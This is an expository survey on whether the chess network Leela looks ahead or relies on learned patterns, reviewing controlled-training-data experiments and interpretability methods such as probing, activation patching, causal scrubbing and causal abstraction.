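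Marosi and Antal gave one of the networks 3,072 examples of replies to checks by a knight. A knight's check cannot be blocked, so the examples contained only king moves and captures. In new positions with a knight check, the probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where the only legal replies were blocks, it fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, and training on ordinary moves had the same effect. Training on the same number of examples with blocks raised it to 89%. The network trained on knight checks had therefore not learned a general rule for escaping check that it could apply to blocks. However, each set of examples was used in only one training run, and only 92 test positions required a block.

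None of this tests search, because whether a reply leaves the king under attack depends on a single move, and a rule about the current board can determine it. The networks also had no output for predicting mate. But the results suggest that in p.b.'s experiment, networks trained without the motif may score well above zero, and their success with one kind of move may not extend to another.

Marosi and Antal used another measure that could work in p.b.'s experiment. They put the missing replies back into training and counted how much data the networks needed to learn them. They then compared this with the data needed to learn a made-up rule that assigned wrong moves in a consistent way. Untrained networks found the two rules about equally hard, while networks that had learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the made-up rule. This shows that existing knowledge helped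 with the real rule in particular, not just with learning in general. It doesn't show whether that knowledge took the form of patterns or a procedure.

### Retraining on help mates

p.b.'s other proposal, to train Leela further on help mates, would be cheaper because it starts from a finished network. In these problems, where both sides cooperate, Black usually moves first and picks the most helpful move instead of the best defence. A network with a separate procedure for following lines would only have to change how it chooses Black's moves. Unlike the games of Horde, retraining would also give the network information about the new goal.

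However, as Jenner expected, patterns would help too, because a network that has learned many mating positions already has targets to aim for. The network could also succeed after retraining because of something it learned during retraining.

Failure would be hard to interpret as well. A help mate in two takes four half-moves, and 30 legal moves at each give 810,000 possible lines. A narrow search can handle ordinary chess because it considers only plausible moves. In a help mate, Black's best moves are often ones that would be terrible in ordinary chess, such as blocking the king's escape square, so a network that does look ahead might never consider them.

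Some of the controls used for motif removal would make the proposal more informative. The experimenter could retrain Leela only on helpmates in two and test it on helpmates in three, or leave one mating pattern out of the retraining data and see whether Leela still finds it. A second chess network of similar strength, trained so that it could not have learned to look ahead, would be a better comparison than an untrained one, but nobody knows how to build such a network and be sure that it doesn't look ahead. With motif removal, the comparison networks differ only in their training data, which the experimenter controls.

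## What have experiments with controlled training data found?

Researchers have run experiments with controlled training data on tasks much simpler than chess, where they could write or generate the data themselves. Some withheld part of the data, as p.b. proposed, while others kept the data fixed and changed the training objective or the random seed.

### Othello without one of its openings

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, and not the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of positions from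 new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

To test whether the network had memorised move sequences, researchers trained another on 20 million Othello games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network still chose an illegal move in only 0.02% of test positions. Even if only a quarter of those positions came from games that began with C5, and all the errors occurred in that quarter, its error rate there would be just 0.08%.

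Memorised sequences therefore cannot explain the result, though the withheld games were not completely new. Li and colleagues point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The four openings are also rotations or reflections of one another, so every withheld game has a counterpart that begins with another opening. But the network could benefit from this only by learning which squares correspond, because the squares' names contain no information about the shape of the board.

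The withheld opening ruled out one explanation but didn't show what the network computes instead, so the researchers trained probes to read the board from its internal state. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When they altered the internal state so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, the network's predicted moves changed too. A simpler, linear probe was wrong about more than 20% of squares, although *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same network.

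A network that looks ahead in chess has to represent a board it hasn't received as input. The Othello network does this for the present board, but its training didn't require it to represent future boards, because the legal moves depend only on the present position and the players in its training games chose among them at random.

### Teaching a network to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that requires look-ahead. The input lists, in random order, one-way connections between numbered points, then gives a start and a goal. In a single pass, the network has to name the next point on a path to the goal. Unlike in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree task, a point can have several connections leading into it, so working backwards may also require a choice.

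They measured difficulty by how many steps the network must look ahead. If the path to the goal has six steps but every wrong branch ends after two, two steps are enough to find the right branch. They then trained the same small network, with six layers, on three kinds of graph:

- Random graphs, in which one or two steps were nearly always enough.
- Star-shaped graphs, with several separate chains leading out from the start.
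- "Balanced" graphs, which needed each number of steps up to 20 equally often. Extra points and connections made shortcuts useless, such as recognising the start because nothing leads into it.

The researchers trained each network on 883 million examples of graphs with up to 41 points, after removing exact copies of the test examples. The network trained on random graphs often failed when it had to look five steps ahead, even though its training data included such cases. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph. A huge amount of data was therefore not enough, because a network could solve most of the random graphs without searching. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data*, a theoretical paper from 2025, makes a similar claim in its title.

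This matters for Leela because recognising patterns may also help more than long calculation in most chess positions. But deep combinations are much more common in Leela's training games than long searches were in the random graphs, so we can't conclude that Leela failed to learn to search.

### How the network finds the path

Suppose the start is point 1, the goal is point 5, and there are two branches:

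1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5

1 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9

The network keeps, for each point, a record of which other points one can reach from it. It extends these records in parallel, roughly as follows:

1. Each point's record contains the points directly after it, so the record for 2 contains 3, and the record for 4 contains 5.
2. The next layer merges records. Since 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 4, the record for 2 now also contains 4.
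3. The layer after that merges the record for 2 with the record for 4, which contains 5.
4. Point 2 leads to the goal and point 6 does not, so the network chooses 2.

If every merge used the largest records available, the distance covered would double with each layer, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions. The network can also build the records in the other direction, storing for each point the points from which it can be reached.

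To test this account, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and traced which ones affected the answer. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected the output to every point on the correct path. By this measure, they could explain almost all the examples they examined in the trained networks, but they did not detect the algorithm in an untrained one. They acknowledge that the trained networks may also use other rules, because the method discarded attention steps that did not fit the account.

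This is search in the sense used for Leela, because the network follows several branches and chooses between them by where they lead. It does this in one pass, without a loop. But as in Sanford and colleagues' pointer task, every place on the path has its own token, unlike positions in chess.

In another controlled test, a network trained only on balanced graphs that needed up to 12 steps also solved those that needed 13 or 14, but no more. Internal analysis found that it merged records, though often not the largest ones available. It had more layers than it needed to cover 12 steps, and training had never required it to cover more. Its answers alone could have suggested, wrongly, that it had learned a separate pattern for each length. A chess network that fails on long mates could likewise have learned a search that covers only a limited number of moves.

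### Larger graphs

As the maximum graph size increased, the share of networks that succeeded at the training task fell almost to zero. For each maximum size, the researchers trained 14 networks with different seeds, all with eight layers and the same width, on 236 million balanced examples. They counted a network as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training task.

On graphs with up to 31 points, networks with more parameters reached mediocre performance sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how long they took to learn the full algorithm. Letting the networks write out their search in steps made the task easier, so three or four layers were enough, but larger graphs again took much longer to learn.

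These results are about what transformers learn, not what they can compute in principle. The networks were also very small and trained only on graphs. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger networks, training that gradually increases in difficulty, or designs that repeat their layers might do better.

### Answering a question from two facts

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon is the bridge between these two facts. If a language model answers correctly without writing anything first, it may have found the bridge and used it to look up the second fact. It may instead have relied on training texts that mention the song and Yoko Ono together. This is hard to rule out because it would mean searching all of the model's training data.

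Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided the problem by training a transformer from scratch on random facts. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, making 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own and the answers to many two-step questions, but no answers that combined facts from a reserved 5%. This resembles p.b.'s experiment, in which the network has learned the moves of a sacrifice but was never trained on a label for the mate.

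The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the 95% of facts that were not reserved. After about 50 times as much training, it correctly answered nearly all of them. Improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. On questions that combined the reserved facts, the network did not improve, even after 2 million steps.

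Inspecting the network suggested why. Early in training, it had mostly stored the answers directly. Late in training, its lower layers looked up the bridge and its upper layers used it to look up the answer. Storing the 40,000 facts and roughly 274,000 two-step answers in the training data takes about 314,000 entries. The two-step method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training penalised large parameters, which favoured the smaller solution. p.b. expects a similar turning point in a network that moves from stored patterns to a general procedure.

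The need for two copies also explains the failure. The network had stored the reserved facts in its lower layers, but no training question had required them as a second step, so the upper layers had no copy. It therefore found the right bridge but could not look up the second fact. A chess network could fail p.b.'s test for the same reason if it predicted the sacrifice correctly but its later layers lacked the knowledge of mates needed there. In that case, failing the test would not show that the network never looks ahead.

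A second task supports this explanation. The network had to compare two entities, for example by age, and it succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison. It could look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. A version that reused parameters across layers also did better on two-step questions about the reserved facts.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how much the long training achieves. In transformers that share parameters between layers, it found the same reasoning path before and after grokking on familiar data. It describes grokking as connecting memorised facts to a path that already exists, whereas in the earlier account the second step forms during grokking. The two studies used different designs, so each account could be correct for the networks studied.

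### Invented facts in language models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, applied this kind of control to ordinary language models. They invented 693 groups of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 groups, the training data contained both the facts and the answer to the two-step question, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for the test.

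The researchers trained four models this way, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 30 wordings of each question and answer. The models learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could check gave the correct answer about the same probability as the answer to another question chosen at random.

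One possible reason is that the model stores the second fact in earlier layers than the first, so it finds the bridge too late to look up the second fact. If that were the only problem and facts were spread evenly across layers, the order would be right about half the time. Training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones hardly changed performance. Training the model to represent the bridge at a chosen layer didn't help either, because what it learned did not carry over to new questions.

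The results changed when the facts were easier to connect:

| Source of the two facts | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, given in the prompt among ten unrelated groups | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

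Success with facts from the same document is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because the model can link Russ directly to Showing during training. The result in the last row is more convincing. In that experiment, the researchers taught Llama facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that combined these facts with something Llama already knew, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No text could have connected Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, before the experiment.

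Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it should have answered about 65% of the two-step questions if it combined facts perfectly. It answered 20%, roughly three-tenths of that number.

Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can reason in two steps without writing them down. The result shows that Llama combined the facts, but it might have partly combined them during training. Learning that Nadia's language is Scala could have made the model's representation of Nadia more like its representation of Scala, including the link to Odersky. Ruling this out would require evidence that the model represents Scala when it answers and uses that representation.

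A model tested on facts from its pretraining data may succeed because it has read the complete answer there. But the failure with two invented facts might have led researchers to conclude wrongly that models cannot combine facts at all. According to Balesni and colleagues, Anthropic's study found both two-step circuits and shortcuts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why two known facts may not connect

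*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models found the right bridge but their later layers often did not use it. Balesni and colleagues had suggested that when a model recalls a fact learned in training, it represents the name "Hay" as a word to output, while the second lookup requires the name in a form suitable as an input.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this explanation. It attributes the failure to how further training stores a fact, which is as an answer to give rather than as an entity the next step can use. Models combined facts stored in the second form more often than facts they already knew. If this holds widely, the failure with two invented facts reflects how the models learned them more than a limit on reasoning in a single pass.

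Models can also struggle to pick out the relevant facts when the prompt supplies all of them. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to guess when the prompt contains irrelevant chains of facts. A three-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Guo and colleagues analysed its internals and traced this change to a mechanism for ignoring the irrelevant chains.

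Combining two facts is much simpler than search, because once the model has the bridge, it needs one particular lookup and has no alternative routes to compare.

### A search completed during training

Wang and colleagues also built a task that seems to require a large search. The training data omitted the ages of some entities and only compared them with others whose ages it included. To compare two entities whose ages were omitted, someone working from the list of facts would have to find two suitable intermediaries. Each entity in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each intermediary in more than 900.

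A transformer that kept training long after it had fit its training data answered 99.3% of these questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, scored between 11.3% and 37.3% with the relevant facts in their prompts. Guessing would score 33.3%.

When Wang and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found the same mechanism as in the simpler comparison task. During training, the network had inferred most of the missing ages from the comparisons. To answer a question, it looked up two ages and compared them, so its high scores were not evidence that it had learned to search.

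Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks learned from Stockfish's results, but this network had no search program to supply the missing values. A chess network can't use this solution for most positions, because they are new and it can't have worked out their values beforehand. It could still have prepared a value for a common arrangement of pieces in the same way.

### Preparing for later words

When a language model processes one word, it often computes information that helps with later words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two possible explanations. In "pre-caching", training favours this information because it will be useful later. The other explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the information helps with the next word and also happens to help with later ones.

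"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether a network computes information at earlier tokens specifically to help predict later ones (pre-caching), or only reuses information that was already useful at the earlier tokens. The experiment keeps the data the same and changes the training procedure. Normally, an error at the tenth token also adjusts the computation at the third, if the network used information from there. In "myopic" training, the network can still read information from earlier tokens, but errors at later tokens don't adjust how it computed that information. If myopic training gives equally good predictions, the network doesn't need pre-caching.

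They first tried a task that rewards preparation. The network reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each step it usually has to output the current number, but with probability p it must output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network can get the ten sines it needs by computing one at each step and storing it for later. Computing all ten at once is much harder. When each step had a 1% chance of needing the sines (p = 0.01), the network had an error of 0.096 after normal training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes found the stored sines in the normally trained networks, even though any given sine had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

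On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, had a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not read earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

The gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. However, the models tested had already been trained normally before the experiment, so part of their gap may come from having to change methods.

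*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined how far ahead this preparation reaches. On text produced by a formal grammar, a model's internal state mainly contained information about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task that rewards working backwards from the end, it contained information about much later tokens. As with the graph searches, the training task affected how far ahead the model prepared.

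Pre-caching differs from look-ahead because a stored sine is a result the model computes now and keeps for later, and it doesn't represent anything still to come. The rhyming word that Claude prepared in advance is closer to look-ahead.

### The same data, a different network

Even fully controlled training data doesn't determine what a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a new output layer.

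On new examples similar to the training data, the copies had nearly identical accuracy, between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested a shortcut that the training data encouraged, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. This fails when the subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would have given 50%.

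*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies relying on the shortcut and those taking account of grammar lay in separate regions of parameter space. Some of the variation therefore reflects different kinds of solution, not just small differences in how well the copies had learned the same one.

McCoy and colleagues needed a test on unfamiliar data to find differences between networks, since the usual test would have revealed almost none, even across a hundred training runs. Two chess networks could likewise play equally well in ordinary games while only one looks ahead in unusual positions. The detailed studies of Leela's look-ahead cover a single trained network, and a second run on the same games might have produced different mechanisms.

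### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also give the same correct answers by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two algorithms that networks learn for addition that wraps around, as when 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

With 12 at the top, 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from that line. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the numbers are further apart, and for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6 it is the centre itself, which gives no direction. A network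 can handle such cases by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

Small changes in a network's width or attention strength produced sharp switches between the algorithms, and many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm. Even an experimenter who knew the whole training set and checked every sum could not tell from the correct answers which algorithm a network used.

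The two algorithms differ more at some levels of description than at others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single method related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. Groups of units in both kinds of network narrow down the answer in roughly this way.

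As with Anderson's pictures and statements, a difference of this kind would not affect whether Leela looks ahead.

### Where the data were enough

Controlled data usually ruled out an explanation, while internal inspection identified the method that the network used instead.

| Experiment | What the controlled test established | What required inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Othello without C5 | Memorised sequences don't explain legal moves | The network represents the present board |
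| Graph search | The kind of training data decides whether search works reliably | The network merges records of reachable points |
| Random facts | Long training allows new combinations, but not of reserved facts | The upper layers lack copies of those facts |
| Invented facts in language models | A new fact can combine with a known one | Why two new facts do not connect |
| Myopic training | Small models need little pre-caching for ordinary text | Which results a network stores for later |
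| Repeated BERT runs | Equal scores can hide different generalisation | Some copies lie in separate regions of parameter space |
| Clock arithmetic | Correct sums don't identify the algorithm | Which algorithm each network uses |

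## What would interpretability have to show to rule search out?

To show that a network never searches, researchers have to account for all of it, because a search could be hidden in any part they haven't explained. They can show that it looks ahead without understanding the whole network, by finding one pathway through which its representation of a future move affects its present move.

A network may store information in a form that a probe cannot read, so a failed probe doesn't rule search out. An experimenter who had tried only a linear probe on the Othello network might have concluded that it didn't represent the board. Future chess positions are harder to probe for. Jenner's team considered probing for them at the start of their project, but whether a linear probe succeeds depends on how the experimenter encodes the position. They also didn't know whether Leela would represent the most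 likely future position, several plausible ones, or a separate one for each first move.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks represent each symbol by a direction in their internal state and its position by how large the activations are. A chess network could store the successive moves of a line in the same way, and a method that looks for a separate direction for each move would miss them. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody had yet found a variable stored non-linearly like this in a pretrained large language model.

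### Three kinds of negative result

The weakest negative result is that researchers looked for search and didn't find it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely their methods were to detect search if the network was doing it.

A stronger result is that search contributes little to the network's performance. Researchers could establish this without proving that search is absent, for example by showing that other mechanisms can produce nearly all of the network's good moves. p.b. makes this claim about calculation in Leela, so p.b. doesn't need to show that Leela never searches.

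The strongest result would be that the network never searches, meaning that it doesn't compare lines in any position. A small effect on the chosen moves is not enough to show this, because Leela can contain information about the right continuation and still play something else, as Sandmann and colleagues found.

A convincing case that no search exists would have to meet four requirements:

1. An explanation without search reproduces the network's choices, including its mistakes, in hard and unfamiliar positions.
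2. The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out are too small or too simple to hold a search.
3. The methods detect search in networks that are known to search.
4. Rival explanations fail tests that the favoured explanation passes.

Hard positions matter because an explanation can fail on them and still do well on average. The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected made up only 2.5% of their collection, so an explanation that got all of them wrong could still match Leela's choices in the other 97.5%. A strong network's mistakes are useful because two explanations of the network will both predict the best move most of the time but may predict different errors.

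The size of the unexplained part also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 22% of the channels in their Sokoban network. If the same share of Leela's internal state were unexplained, that part would hold about 10,800 numbers. A search that considers two moves at each turn for seven half-moves has 128 lines, so there would be about 84 numbers for each line.

Some unexplained parts of a network leave less room for hidden search than others. Leela's last sub-network, for example, works on each square separately, so any information it has about later moves on other squares must come from earlier layers. If only this sub-network remained unexplained, researchers would already have explained those layers.

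### Testing the methods on networks that search

A positive control is a network known to search. Researchers could write its weights by hand, or train one on a task that it can't solve reliably without searching, as Saparov and colleagues did with graphs. The Sokoban networks are possible controls too, though they search only in a limited sense. The studies of Leela compared it with untrained copies, which helps to detect false alarms, but didn't test their methods on a chess network known to search.

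Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method detects 90% of the searches that researchers have planted in test networks, and raises a false alarm in 5% of networks without search. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a new network searches applies the method and finds nothing. The probability that the network searches is now

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The result is useful, but it still leaves about a 10% chance that the network is searching. Someone who began at 90% would only drop to about 49%.

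The detection rate is itself uncertain. If it comes from 18 successes in 20 test networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. It may also be much lower for searches that arise in ordinary training. Starting again from 50%, the probability of search after a negative result would be:

| Share of real searches the method detects | Probability of search after a negative result |
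|---|---|
| 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 40% | 39% |

Planted searches may be easier to find than learned ones, because the researchers know what form the search takes and where to look for it. They are also likely to plant a procedure with separate steps and a clear representation of each line. A search that a chess network learned on its own may be spread over many squares, share its components with pattern recognition, and run only in unusual positions. Cruz's results suggest that whatever Leela does is specialised in this way.

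To make the test more realistic, one team could plant different kinds of search in networks that also play ordinary chess, with some searches affecting only a few positions in a thousand. A second team would then examine these networks, mixed with others that don't search, without knowing which are which.

The false alarm rate is harder to measure, because researchers would need networks that certainly don't search. They would have to use weak networks, or networks whose weights they wrote themselves.

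A second method helps only if it can find searches that the first one misses. With the same rates and independent errors, two negative results would lower the probability of search from 50% to about 1%. But a probe and a patching experiment that both test the landing squares of future moves will miss those moves if the network stores them elsewhere.

### Two explanations of the same sacrifice

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. The match is good if changing that part affects the network's output the same way changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

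A simplified version of the knight sacrifice on g6 shows how this works. White's rook stands on d4 or d3, from where it can reach h4 or h3 respectively. Black has one defender, either a pawn on g5, which can capture on h4, or a bishop on c8, which can capture on h3. Nothing else on the board affects the outcome.

| White's rook | Black's defender | Does the sacrifice work? |
|---|---|---|
| d4 | Pawn on g5 | No, the pawn takes the rook on h4 |
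| d4 | Bishop on c8 | Yes |
| d3 | Pawn on g5 | Yes |
| d3 | Bishop on c8 | No, the bishop takes the rook on h3 |

A network that looks ahead could first work out where the rook will land, then check whether the defender can capture it there. A network that relies on patterns could have one detector for a rook on d4 with a bishop on c8 and another for a rook on d3 with a pawn on g5, and play the sacrifice if either is active. Both would choose correctly on all four boards.

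To tell them apart, an experimenter can use the two boards on which the sacrifice fails. The experimenter runs the network on the board with the rook on d4 and the pawn on g5, but replaces the network's representation of the rook's landing square with the one from the other board. If the network looks ahead, it now represents the rook as landing on h3, where the pawn cannot capture it, so it should play the sacrifice, which it rejects on both original boards.

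In the network with pattern detectors, both detectors are inactive on both boards. Copying either detector's state from one board to the other therefore changes nothing, and the network still rejects the sacrifice. This experiment is activation patching with a specific prediction about the new output.

The experimenter has to copy the network's representation of the rook's landing square, h3, without copying the information that the rook stands on d3. Copying the rook's position would amount to moving the rook, and the pattern network would then correctly play the sacrifice too. One check is to take the representation from a board where a rook reaches h3 from a3. If the network represents the landing square, the rook's starting square shouldn't matter.

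Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant affect the network's answers. The researcher writes the explanation as a series of steps and assigns each step to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces each part's activity with its activity on another input, chosen at random from those that should give the same result at that step. If the explanation is right, these replacements won't change the network's answers.

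According to the pattern explanation, the detector for a rook on d4 and a bishop on c8 is inactive on three of the four boards, so swapping its activity among those three should not affect the network's output. If this part of the network instead represents where the rook will land, the swaps will mix up h3 and h4, and the network will make mistakes. This test is especially useful for ruling search out because the researcher can scramble everything the pattern explanation treats as irrelevant without having to guess how a hidden search would store its information.

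An explanation can score well on average and still miss a search. Suppose a network judges 95% of sacrifices correctly and gets 93% right after scrubbing, where guessing would give 50%. The explanation then accounts for 43 of the 45 points above chance, or about 96%. But if search had determined the answer in two positions out of a hundred, scrubbing it away could produce this loss. The researcher would have to examine the positions in which the answer changed.

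### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The rule in the simplified chess problem is XOR, or "exactly one of two". The sacrifice works if the rook is on d4 or the pawn is on g5, but not both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR and similar functions, then counted the explanations that passed the usual tests.

One of their networks had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output. They first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

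Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. When they widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Training the same network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four functions. Chess networks may therefore have fewer explanations too, because they have to use the same parameters for many purposes. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

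Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. To settle whether a network searches, it would be enough for every explanation that passed the tests to give the same answer to that question. Thousands of explanations of a chess network might disagree about where it detects a guarded square, yet none of them might involve comparing lines of play.

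Another reply is to use stricter tests. A circuit that works by itself may not be what the full network uses, since removing everything else creates a different network. Researchers should also show that the parts they left out don't affect the answer, which causal scrubbing is designed to test. Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable. Méloux and colleagues ask why a completely different explanation should be dismissed just because it needs one more component, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

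### When the mapping does the work

A network rarely uses one unit for each variable, so researchers train a reversible function that turns the numbers in a layer into new numbers, some of which should correspond to variables in the algorithm. They swap only those numbers between inputs, convert the result back to the original form, and let the network finish its computation. The function is usually linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

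Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it if there is no limit on the recoding. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states in every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm's variables.

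If the internal state identifies the input, a flexible enough recoding can compute any variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can also pick an internal state that makes the network give the required output. The recoding itself then carries out the algorithm, so researchers using it could find look-ahead in a chess network that relies on patterns, or a list of patterns in one that looks ahead.

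Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Using a flexible recoding, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random parameters, even though those models could not do the task.

In another experiment, a network had to distinguish cases where both pairs of objects matched or neither did from cases where only one pair matched. One possible algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Another compares only the first pair separately and does the rest in one step. When flexible recodings were allowed, both algorithms fitted the trained network almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit is not evidence for one over the other.

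The general proof doesn't apply to linear recodings, but they can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a slightly extended rotation, which is still linear, on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Under this recoding, the model appeared to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, a rule that English doesn't have. The recoding had linked a direction in the model's internal state that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that makes plural verbs more likely.

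A similar mistake could happen with Leela. If one direction separates boards by whether h4 is guarded and another makes sacrifices more likely in general, a recoding could link them. Changing the information about h4 would then change the move, even if Leela did not normally use that information to choose its move.

The 2026 study includes a small positive control, in which the same analysis was run on a rule the model does follow, that singular subjects take singular verbs. The researchers plotted how the model's output changed across the two dimensions of the recoding. For the real rule, inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching verb, whereas for the false rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb.

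### How much can better tests repair?

Geiger and colleagues partly accept the conclusion of the 2025 proof. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a recoding gives complete control over the network in terms of that algorithm, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

A circuit for the task with two pairs of objects illustrates the problem. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. These two results determine whether the second pair matches, so a recoding can derive that comparison from them even though the circuit never computes it separately. In chess, a recoding could likewise derive a fact about the future position from facts about the present board and the network's final choice.

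Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by making separate comparisons, the child should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. Some flexible recodings fail this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a recoding on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

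To rule out search, researchers could therefore limit the recoding in advance, train it on some motifs, and test it on others. They should also give rival explanations recodings of the same size and repeat the analysis on an untrained network. If the pattern explanation still fits on new motifs and the look-ahead explanation doesn't, that would be evidence against look-ahead. But the look-ahead explanation could still have failed because the network stores future moves in a form that the permitted recodings can't reach. Loosening the limit reduces the risk of missing a real search this way, but makes false matches more likely. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to set the limit.

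### Arithmetic by many small rules

Showing what the network does instead of searching would be more convincing. The closest work is on arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, instead of a general procedure like the one children learn at school.

An invented example shows how such rules could add 27 and 64. One group of neurons supports every answer from 85 to 94, because the numbers are roughly 30 and 60. Another supports every answer that ends in 1, because the last digits are 7 and 4. Only 91 gets support from both groups, so the model reaches the right answer without carrying a one.

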